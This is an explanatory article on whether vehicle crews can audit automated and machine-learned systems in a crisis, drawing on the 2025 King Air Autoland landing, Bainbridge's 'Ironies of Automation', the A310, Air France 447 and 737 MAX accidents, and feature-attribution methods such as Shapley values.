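# Can a crew audit an onboard AI's decisions during a crisis?

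## What does it mean for a crew to audit an onboard AI's reasons?

Aircraft, ships, cars and spacecraft carry automatic systems that steer, brake, give warnings or diagnose faults, and some of these systems act before anyone aboard has worked out what is wrong. Auditing such a system means checking, against evidence that the system does not control, why it acted and whether the reason was sound. The crew are the people aboard who operate or supervise the vehicle, including a driver who supervises driver assistance but not a passenger. Most onboard automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The rest uses machine-learned models, which learn their behaviour from data, and "AI" now usually refers to these. Learned models are harder to audit, but rule-based software already presents much of the difficulty, as a flight over Colorado in December 2025 shows.

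### An emergency landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing out of Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Two Garmin systems took control without a command from either of them: Emergency Descent Mode, which starts a descent when cabin pressure falls too low, and Autoland, which picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, whose statement appears in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the systems engaged because cabin altitude had passed a safe limit. (Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin.)

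The pilots had to decide at once whether to let Autoland continue. They were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the pressure had gone, and they could only leave the whole system on or cancel it. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio added that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. The pilots left it on and monitored it, and the operator says they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Both were conscious throughout, but a synthetic voice announced on the tower frequency "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The controller thought the King Air had no working radio and cleared it to land on any runway. It landed safely.

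The only account of the pilots' thinking comes from the operator, which has its own interest in the story. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, opened an investigation. In its first statement, reprinted in AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA said the landing followed a loss of communication with controllers and did not mention cabin pressure. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland and this was still its only recorded real-world activation, so there are no other cases to compare.

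### Record, explanation, faithful explanation, proof

A crew in this position might want a record of what the system did, and the King Air left a fairly good one. Public tracking data show a wide circle southeast of the airport before the aircraft lined up with runway 30R, and an archive of tower radio holds the automatic broadcasts. Anyone can use these to work out where the aircraft went and when, but not why Autoland took over or why it picked that airport.

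To audit an AI's reasons, a crew needs an explanation, which is an account of why the system acted, in a form the crew can use. "Pilot incapacitation" was an explanation of sorts, because it gave controllers a reason for the computer's landing that they could act on. But it was false. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the operator's complaint that the automated messages led to the incorrect early reports about the pilots. The message can be explained without a malfunction or deceit. Garmin built Autoland for a crew that can no longer act, and the message presumably reflects that assumption whenever the system engages.

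A faithful explanation names the factors that actually caused the decision. According to the operator, that factor was cabin altitude, but published descriptions of Autoland's triggers differ slightly. AIN lists loss of pressurization alongside a period without pilot input. The Air Current describes Autoland as following sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* mentions only a lack of pilot interaction. These may be separate triggers, or they may be steps in one sequence in which the pressure falls, the descent mode starts, nobody touches the controls, and Autoland follows. The difference matters to a pilot who wants to know whether touching a control would have kept Autoland off. A plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, so researchers have to test it, typically by changing a factor and seeing whether the decision changes.

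Even if the two pilots had known for certain that cabin altitude was the cause, they would not have known whether the landing would work. That had to be shown separately, and for Autoland it was shown during certification, through a long flight-test campaign and an analysis of failure modes. But the safety case assumed a crew unable to fly. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight without its pilots has little chance of ending well, and this allowed Garmin to certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. Those need double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and the safety target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Autoland is plainly safer than having no pilot at all, but it may or may not be safer than two conscious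 pilots on oxygen, and the certification did not cover that comparison. The successful landing doesn't settle the question either, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

Conversely, engineers can show that an action is safe without knowing the reason for it. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately verified program that checks a complex system's commands and replaces unsafe ones. It can keep a vehicle within its limits even when the crew has no idea why the complex system issued a bad command. Some in the industry think this is enough. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes Ford, who would verify features by their behaviour and their effect on safety: "The pilot doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software." This is a sensible principle for certification, but it is less convincing for a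 pilot who must decide whether to leave a system on. Every proof of safety rests on assumptions, and the reason for an action may reveal that one of them is false, as on the King Air, where the false assumption was being broadcast over the radio.

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The pilots did not over-rely on Autoland by leaving it engaged, because it flew a sound landing. Even so, The Air Current judges that they would almost certainly have been blamed for a bad outcome, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly.

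### Why a decision can be closed to the crew

A crew's time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which the crew can change the outcome. It may be shorter than the time a person needs to understand an explanation. The King Air's crew had many minutes before touchdown, but the takeover came while they were dealing with a pressure failure. Engineers call an automated action that the operator did not expect an "automation surprise". Such surprises do harm by weakening situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The Air Current gives the example of an autopilot that disconnects with little warning, which can leave the pilot flying an aircraft whose state he has not been following.

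Transparency means that information is available about what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A decision can also be closed because of concealment, which means that the system or its maker withheld information bearing on the decision. There was some concealment, in this neutral sense, on the King Air. Autoland cannot perform a go-around, in which a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away for another attempt. The Air Current found no mention of this in the flight manual supplement, which describes the system only at a high level. Garmin and the FAA also declined to specify which certification requirements they had relaxed. None of this suggests an intention to mislead. Garmin had given more thought to frantic passengers than to what a conscious pilot would want. But a pilot who counted on a go-around would have learned only close to the ground that Autoland could not perform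 one. Most of the evidence on concealment by a system itself comes from language models outside vehicles.

The remaining obstacle is that a trained neural network's computation may have no form that a person can read. Garmin's Autoland does not have this problem, because it is deterministic and Garmin set out to make its choice of airport explainable in terms of factors such as runway dimensions, wind and precipitation.

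### Why a neural network has no line that states its reason

In rule-based software, an engineer writes explicit conditions, such as "if cabin altitude exceeds this limit, begin a descent." Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification requires developers to link the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each requirement. If the software does something odd, an engineer can trace the output back through the program to the condition that triggered it.

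A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, say an aircraft's speed, mass and flap setting. Each unit in the network multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve; further units do the same with what comes out. A small network with one such layer can be written

h = σ(W₁x + b₁), y = W₂h + b₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, σ is the curve, and y is the output, perhaps an estimate of stopping distance. Nobody chooses the values of the weights. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary ones, compares the network's output with the right answer on a great many examples, and each time shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Avionics News (2023) draws the same contrast for image recognition: no engineer writes the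 software command by command, and an algorithm tunes a statistical model on millions of images instead.

The code contains only the instructions to multiply, add and apply the curve, and it can be identical in a network that spots other aircraft and one that estimates stopping distance. Only the weights differ. Each weight affects many outputs, and each output depends on a great many weights, so no single weight is a reason. An engineer who wants to know whether the network gave a warning because the runway was wet has nowhere to look that up. Software testing has the same problem. Testers of conventional programs measure how much of the code their tests have run, since an untried branch may hide an error. In a neural network, a single test can exercise every unit, so the measure is worthless because it can reach 100 per cent after one test.

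Even when people can't read an ordinary network's reasoning, it gives the same output for the same input every time once engineers freeze its weights after training. People can also learn something about its reasons. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after the decision. Language models also write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before they answer or act. The trace reads like a reason, but whether it gives the real one is an open question in each case. Even readable code takes an engineer a few hours and access to the source to understand, and a pilot doesn't have that time during an emergency.

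### Learned systems aboard crewed vehicles in 2026

People supervise learned systems most often in cars. Driver assistance commonly uses trained networks to detect lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and the car steers or brakes based on those detections while the driver watches.

The most advanced systems in aviation are experimental. *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Muntean's CNN report of May 2026, describes a flight over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan fitted with the Merlin Pilot, a system made by the startup Merlin Labs. A language-processing model listened to a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft turned to its new course. Later it flew the approach down to touchdown in a slight crosswind. The test pilot could hear the controller's instruction, so he had independent evidence for checking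 the turn, but not for checking how the software handled the crosswind. Muntean does not specify how much of the flying, as opposed to the radio work, relies on learned models. Merlin is seeking FAA certification and has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo planes. In Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot free passenger flights* (2026), the company's chief technology officer calls uncrewed civil flight "a very long game" and expects the system to fly with a human pilot first and with a single pilot later.

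Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford, told Muntean that designers intend the newer AI-assisted systems to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation can. That range is part of their appeal, but unexpected situations are also where a crew has the least experience to judge the system by.

Military test aircraft carry learned software too. SAE International's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the German software company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab completed a series of AI test flights, which they announced in June 2025.

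Some airliner cockpits now have machine-learning systems that advise the pilots. In December 2025 ANAC, the Brazilian regulator, issued a special condition for an Embraer runway overrun warning system that uses small frozen neural networks. The system alerts the pilots but cannot operate the controls, so it is classed as Level 1, AI that only assists. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that an Embraer system of the same name received European approval in July for the E-Jet E2 airliners. It is probably the same system, although the article does not mention neural networks and ANAC does not name the aircraft. During the final approach, the system repeatedly calculates whether the remaining runway is long enough, using speed, mass, flaps, braking capacity and runway condition. The crew can respond by going around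 or braking differently. More ambitious advisers are at the demonstration stage, including FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps a crew compare options. Its maker says in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the pilots should be able to trace its reasoning.

No airliner is known to use machine learning for flight-critical control. Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* stated in July 2026 that the industry had not let learned systems make such decisions, because regulators want proof of predictable behaviour in every operating condition. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of such systems. EASA (2026), the European regulator, notes that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour and that operators may trust it too much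 or too little. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

The nearest thing to a counterexample is Embraer's automatic takeoff system for the E195-E2, which ANAC certified late in 2026. AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* reports that the system controls pitch and bank from the takeoff run into the initial climb and is the first of its kind on a commercial aircraft. AVweb calls it software-based and does not mention machine learning. The FAA has proposed extra requirements for the system that concern variations in rotation speed (the speed at which the nose lifts) caused by sensor inaccuracies and system tolerances, as one would expect with conventional automation.

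## Why can a crew lose track of a fast automatic system?

Most automatic systems on crewed vehicles have a person assigned to watch them and take over if they fail. The best-known argument that this job can be impossible comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper predates the learned systems described above. It covers mostly chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from flight decks, and the computers it discusses followed rules that engineers had written. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, reports that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's short paper by late 2016.

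### Bainbridge's argument

Automation leaves the operator with two jobs: monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments published as early as 1950 showed that even a well-motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore use an automatic alarm to monitor the system. Someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working, but an operator who has seen it work for months probably won't be checking.

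Bainbridge's main argument, though, is that even an alert, well-trained operator "has been given an impossible task." Engineers install a computer to make certain decisions because it makes them better than a person does. If they can specify those decisions completely, the computer will make them faster, weigh more factors at once and apply its criteria more exactly. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because that would mean doing the same calculation at the same speed. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, the operator has only that same judgement to assess them with. When operator and computer disagree, there is no good ground for preferring either.

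Taking over is hard because someone who has only been monitoring a process lacks the mental picture that people form when they control it by hand. That picture includes predictions and half-made decisions as well as current readings, and it takes time to build. Plant operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who lacks this picture and must act quickly has very little information to go on. Automation surprises do the most harm in this state, because the operator has no recent prediction to compare with what the system has just done. Consistent with this, Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation doing the same work.

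Bainbridge argues that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result can't trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement starts. Such methods may not be the most technically efficient, so engineers may have to give up some of the speed or accuracy for which they installed the computer.

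She did not think this would work for every failure. Where a process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. Where a failure is over within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft follows the same logic. For cases in between, operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised until they could perform them without thinking.

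### Where checking is easier than deciding

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that an operator who cannot repeat a calculation cannot check its result. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a computer choosing where to divert a flight may compare forty airports on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, and no pilot could repeat that comparison in the time available. But a pilot can look up the one airport it picked and see whether the runway is long enough, the weather is good enough and the fuel will last.

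This exception covers many of the slower decisions aboard a vehicle, but it has limits. The pilot's check shows that the airport is adequate, which is usually enough in an emergency, but showing that it is the best of the forty would require repeating the whole comparison. The check also reveals little about why the computer chose that airport, and a system can reach an acceptable answer for a bad reason that will produce an unacceptable one next time. The pilot also needs weather and runway data from a source other than the computer. Continuous control offers fewer such checks. A driver has no equivalent of the runway chart for a steering correction that lasts a tenth of a second, and learns whether it was right from where the car goes.

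The other questionable premise is that human judgement is inadequate. Engineers automate tasks for many reasons, including cost, fatigue and precision. A pilot who lets the autopilot hold altitude for eight hours could still judge whether it is doing so. Bainbridge stated this part of the argument as a conditional, so it applies only to decisions that people make badly.

The experiments she reviewed had mixed results. In a study by Ephrath, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand on a single control task but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Pilots studied by Johannsen and Rouse reported planning further ahead under autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to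 fly it. So automation can also give a crew time to think, if it keeps working during the emergency.

### How long an explanation takes

Suppose a system can explain itself. Let *p* be the time from the first sign of the problem until it has produced an explanation, *u* the further time a person needs to take the explanation in, *j* the time needed to judge it, and *a* the time needed to act. The explanation can help the crew to change the outcome only if

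*p* + *u* + *j* + *a* < *T*

where *T* is the time budget. Meeting this condition doesn't make the explanation true or the crew's judgement right. It only means that the explanation arrives in time to be of use.

A spoken explanation of 15 words lasts 6 seconds at 150 words a minute. While the driver listens, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 180 metres. If the planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the path, recalculates ten times a second, it makes 60 new decisions in that time. Many will be nearly identical, and if the reason was a stationary lorry ahead, it may still hold when the explanation ends. But if the scene has changed, the driver has heard an explanation of a decision that no longer controls the car.

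Suppose an obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, needs about 64 metres to stop from this speed. That leaves the driver 36 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to begin braking, which is about the time it takes to say three words.

Other emergencies allow far more time. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators, on the loss of Air France flight 447, described below, indicates that the pilots could still have recovered the aircraft 55 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and concludes that it was doubtless too late at 97 seconds. The King Air over Colorado announced its landing 19 minutes ahead, so its pilots had at most that long to choose another airport. A life-support fault can be slower still. If carbon dioxide removal stops in a spacecraft with 100 cubic metres of air and four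 people, each breathing out about a kilogram of the gas a day, the concentration takes about 11 hours to rise by one percentage point.

| Situation | Approximate time budget | Longest speech that fits, with no time left to judge or act |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the road, seen at 100 m | 1.2 seconds | 3 words |
| Aircraft upset (Air France 447) | 55 to 97 seconds | 140 to 240 words |
| Diversion (King Air) | up to 19 minutes | 2,850 words |
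| Slow life-support fault | 11 hours | 99,000 words |

On these figures, explanation during the event is not feasible for the road hazard and easy for the life-support fault. The aircraft upset is harder to judge. A minute is enough time to say a sentence or two, but *u* is the time a person needs to understand them while flying an out-of-control aircraft with many alarms going off, and that may be much longer.

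Training can give pilots most of the explanation before a crisis. Pilots who learned in a classroom what a system does and why need only a cue to remember it. In the accidents described below, whether the pilots already understood the system correctly mattered more than how much time they had.

### Interflug's A310 over Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991 an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was making an automatic approach to Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport with 109 people aboard. At 1,550 feet the controller told the crew to go around because the runway was not clear. The pilots pressed the go-around buttons and the autopilot began a normal climb. About 41 seconds later the captain felt that the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward. He believed this had disengaged the autopilot, but it stayed on.

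An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevator, a hinged rear section, with the control column. The larger stabilizer in front of it tilts as a whole, usually to "trim" the aircraft so that the pilot need not keep pushing or pulling. Aviation Safety Network, a user-edited accident database, also reports that the autopilot was moving the stabilizer in the opposite direction to the captain's elevator commands. As he worked harder to lower the nose, the autopilot moved the trim further to raise it.

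After the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the continuing force on the column made the autopilot disconnect automatically, and the pilots didn't notice. With the engines at takeoff thrust and the stabilizer still set to lift the nose, the aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It dived, climbed and stalled again, four times in just over six minutes. The pilots regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally changing the trim, and nobody was hurt.

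German investigators found no technical fault. They concluded that the pilots had not understood how the autopilot worked in go-around mode and did not know they had to press a button to disengage it. They also found that the crew had missed visual and audible alerts. The captain had 6,399 flying hours, but only 730 were on the A310 and most of the rest were on a Soviet turboprop.

The captain had at most about half a minute between his first push and the first stall. "Autopilot still on, trimming nose up" takes 2.4 seconds to say, so there was time for an explanation. But the evidence was confusing, because his own push was helping to cause the behaviour he was trying to correct. Bainbridge had described this difficulty eight years earlier, noting that an operator who takes over after a long spell of monitoring can't easily tell whether the system's response comes from a fault or from a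 mistake in his own handling.

The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes a fatal crash involving the same conflict. The autopilot had driven an A300's stabilizer to its nose-up limit before the captain took control at about 510 feet. He pushed the elevator fully nose-down, but the stabilizer's force was greater. When the crew added thrust to go around, the aircraft pitched up, climbed to about 1,700 feet, stalled and crashed into the landing zone.

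### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. At 2:10:05 the flight computers were receiving conflicting speeds, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which the computers stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

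The cockpit display listed these consequences one after another. BEA found that no message identified their common cause, even though the computers had detected the sudden fall in measured speed and changed the control law because of it. The messages also replaced one another quickly, and reading them distracted the crew from flying. BEA criticised this, but the display can't fully explain the accident. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds", so both men had a rough idea of the cause without the display's help. They did not connect it with the procedure they had practised for unreliable airspeed.

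Meanwhile the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. The flight director may have encouraged him. It shows green crossbars in the middle of the main instrument, and a pilot follows the computed path by keeping the aircraft symbol on them. The bars had vanished when the autopilot disconnected. Four seconds before the main stall warning, they came back without any action by the crew. They were now set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute and indicated a slightly higher nose position. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them, perhaps believing they would hold the cruising altitude. A small text display showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out. BEA also points out that bars seem more believable when they disappear and return, because their return implies that their guidance is valid again.

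At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began to repeat "stall", and the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and BEA considers several possible reasons. The cockpit was already noisy with alarms, and both pilots may have doubted the warning because it had triggered briefly just after the disconnection. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to treat it as false. The pilot flying later said "I have the impression we have speed", so he may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, which is true only while the protections of normal law are working.

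Then the warning stopped, just as the captain came back into the cockpit. The aircraft was still in a deep stall, falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its wings met the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. But the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots, where the system treats readings of that angle as invalid and gives no stall warning without a valid one. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped. To anyone who didn't know the 60-knot rule, this pattern made lowering the nose seem wrong and raising it seem right.

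The pilots could feel little through the controls to warn them of a stall. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot approaching a stall has to pull back harder and harder. On the A330 in alternate law, the pilot did not have to do this, and the stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control, and something close to that happened here.

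The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. BEA's list of causes includes the inconsistent speeds, the pilots' control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall. For an audit, the most troubling fact is that a plain spoken warning, "stall", sounded for 54 seconds and gave the crew the most important information. A pilot needs less than a second to hear that word, so there was enough time, but the crew either did not take it in or did not believe it.

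### The 737 MAX and a function the pilots had not heard of

When Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737 to make the 737 MAX, tests showed that the engines would probably affect the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilts the stabilizer to push the nose down. It operates when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack is high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing added MCAS to meet a certification rule about how heavy the controls feel near a stall, and to make the aircraft handle so much like the previous model that pilots would need no simulator training.

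Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The pilots also saw messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. When the flaps were fully up, an automatic system called MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for about 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for a time, but later retracted them.

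KNKT's timeline shows a repeating cycle from 23:25:27 UTC. MCAS pushed the nose down for a few seconds, the crew trimmed it back up with an electric switch, and some seconds later MCAS started again. This happened 21 times in just over five minutes. For much of that time the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he found 46 seconds after telling the captain he could not locate it. The checklist dealt with a real symptom but could not stop MCAS. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim corrections were shorter. Within a minute the stabilizer was almost fully out of trim and he was pulling with a force of 93 pounds, but the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

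The crew had nine minutes and 21 seconds between the first automatic push and the end of the recording, ample time for an explanation. But nobody aboard could give one, and no instrument displayed one. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that the head of the Indonesian committee said the flight manual and crew training had not included information about MCAS, and that the function relied on a single sensor. Whatever its reasons, it was Boeing, not the software, that kept information about MCAS from the crew.

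Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to respond but did not depend on their knowing about MCAS. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that a crew would respond within 3 seconds, pull back on the column and then trim away the remaining force. KNKT found from the recordings that at the first activation the captain pulled on the column in less than 2 seconds, but did not use the electric trim until MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds. At the second he took 8 seconds. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor error, a different captain responded within 2 to 3 seconds of the first activation. These are only two crews, but they show that a single "reaction time" can hide a large difference between how soon a crew first responds physically and how soon it deals with the problem. Boeing also had not simulated the faulty sensor reading with all the other alarms it caused,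 or the full 2.5 degrees of movement available at low speed. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and decided it was no worse than a single one.

The previous crew's experience suggests that a crew does not always need to know the reason. They had no information about MCAS either, but they used the switches that cut out the stabilizer trim and went on to land in Jakarta. The standard procedure for a fault in the stabilizer's movement applies whatever the cause, and it was enough for that flight. KNKT notes, however, that nothing in the cockpit pointed the accident crew directly from their symptoms to that procedure. The earlier captain's report mentioned the disagreement between the instruments but left out the shaking column, the cut-out switches and the difficulty of controlling the aircraft, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

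Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a wrong angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

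Disclosure did not prevent the second accident, but it is harder to say what that accident shows about disclosure. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the crash, but some participants in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played a larger part than the Ethiopian report allowed. If they are right, the crash is evidence that pilots may not recognise the function when it acts, even after their airline has received a description of it. If the Ethiopian investigators are right, the crash is better evidence about whether a crew could have recovered at all.

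### What carries over to learned systems

All of these aircraft had conventional automation. Strauch, a former accident investigator, argued in 2017 that Bainbridge's concerns were just as relevant to the autonomous road vehicles then in development. His evidence came from older systems, so his claim is a forecast about learned ones. The forecast is safe for the human half of the problem, because drivers don't stay attentive any longer when a neural network is steering, and a driver who has been monitoring still has to build up a picture of the traffic before taking over. The time condition also holds whatever kind of software produces the explanation.

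After each of these accidents, investigators could state the software rule that had surprised the crew, and a pilot could have learned it before takeoff. The A310's autopilot went on trimming while the captain pushed the control column. The A330's stall warning stopped when the measured speed was too low. MCAS acted on a high sensor reading when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. An engineer who examines a trained network after a similar accident may find no such rule, because nobody wrote the behaviour as one. Instructors can still teach pilots what the network is for and where it has failed in tests. But without a rule to teach in advance, they lose the best way to spare the crew from needing an explanation during a crisis.

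A learned system also changes Bainbridge's argument. She assumed that engineers could specify the decisions completely, and concluded that a person was too slow to check whether the computer was following its rules. Engineers cannot specify a learned system's decisions this way, but that does not help the operator. A person or another program can check the output against any requirements it must meet, but there are no written rules for the steps in between, so slowing the system down would not let anyone follow them. Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer decide at a pace and by methods the operator can follow. Engineers can make a network act at a human pace, but to make its methods easy enough to follow, they would usually have to replace it with a simpler model and might lose some of the performance they chose it for.

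Learned systems may also fail less visibly. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", as the autopilot on Air France 447 did when it disconnected. An image classifier shown something unlike its training data will still return one of its usual labels, unless its designers have added a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. Without such a test, the crew gets no signal that the time budget has started to run.

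Better automation would reduce the number of such failures, but Bainbridge foresaw that people would then intervene less often and get less practice. The most successful automated systems may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

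## How can reasons be read out of a neural network on board?

Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour down as rules, so engineers have to work out why it acted. They can change the inputs and see how the output changes, build the model so that part of it is readable, train it to output its reasons in words, or examine the numbers inside it while it runs.

These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need, which can be measured in runs of the network from inputs to output. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model of that name, reports that a version that turns camera images into a path without writing reasons takes 29 milliseconds per run on a workstation graphics processor. A car at 30 metres per second travels a little under a metre in that time, so a method that needs one extra run is fast enough for almost any emergency. A method that needs a million runs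 takes about eight hours, unless engineers spread the work over many processors.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution splits a model's output among its inputs. The best-founded version uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Here the players are inputs, and the winnings might be a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly a car should brake. Let v(S) be the score when the model has only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

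φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average amount an input adds, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

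Suppose the braking score depends on radar (R), camera (C) and map (M), and is 0 without any of them. Radar alone gives 0.2, the camera alone 0.5 and the map alone 0. Radar and camera together give 0.9, radar and map 0.2, camera and map 0.6, and all three give 1. There are six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Radar adds | Camera adds | Map adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, M | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
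| R, M, C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, R, M | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C, M, R | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| M, R, C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| M, C, R | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.65** | **0.05** |

The averages add up to the full score of 1, as Shapley values always do when the score starts at 0. Radar and camera together score 0.2 more than the sum of their separate scores, and each gets half of this bonus. The map adds nothing alone but gets 0.05 because it adds a little when the camera is present. A driver who saw these figures would know that the braking came mainly from the camera, but not what the camera had detected or whether the object was really there.

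Three inputs require eight scores, one for each possible set of inputs, and n inputs require 2ⁿ. With 20 inputs that is 1,048,576 runs, which take 8.4 hours at 29 milliseconds each. This would just fit within the 11 hours of the slow life-support fault described above, but would exceed every other time budget. A camera image has far more than 20 pixels, so engineers have to group them into regions before calculating the scores.

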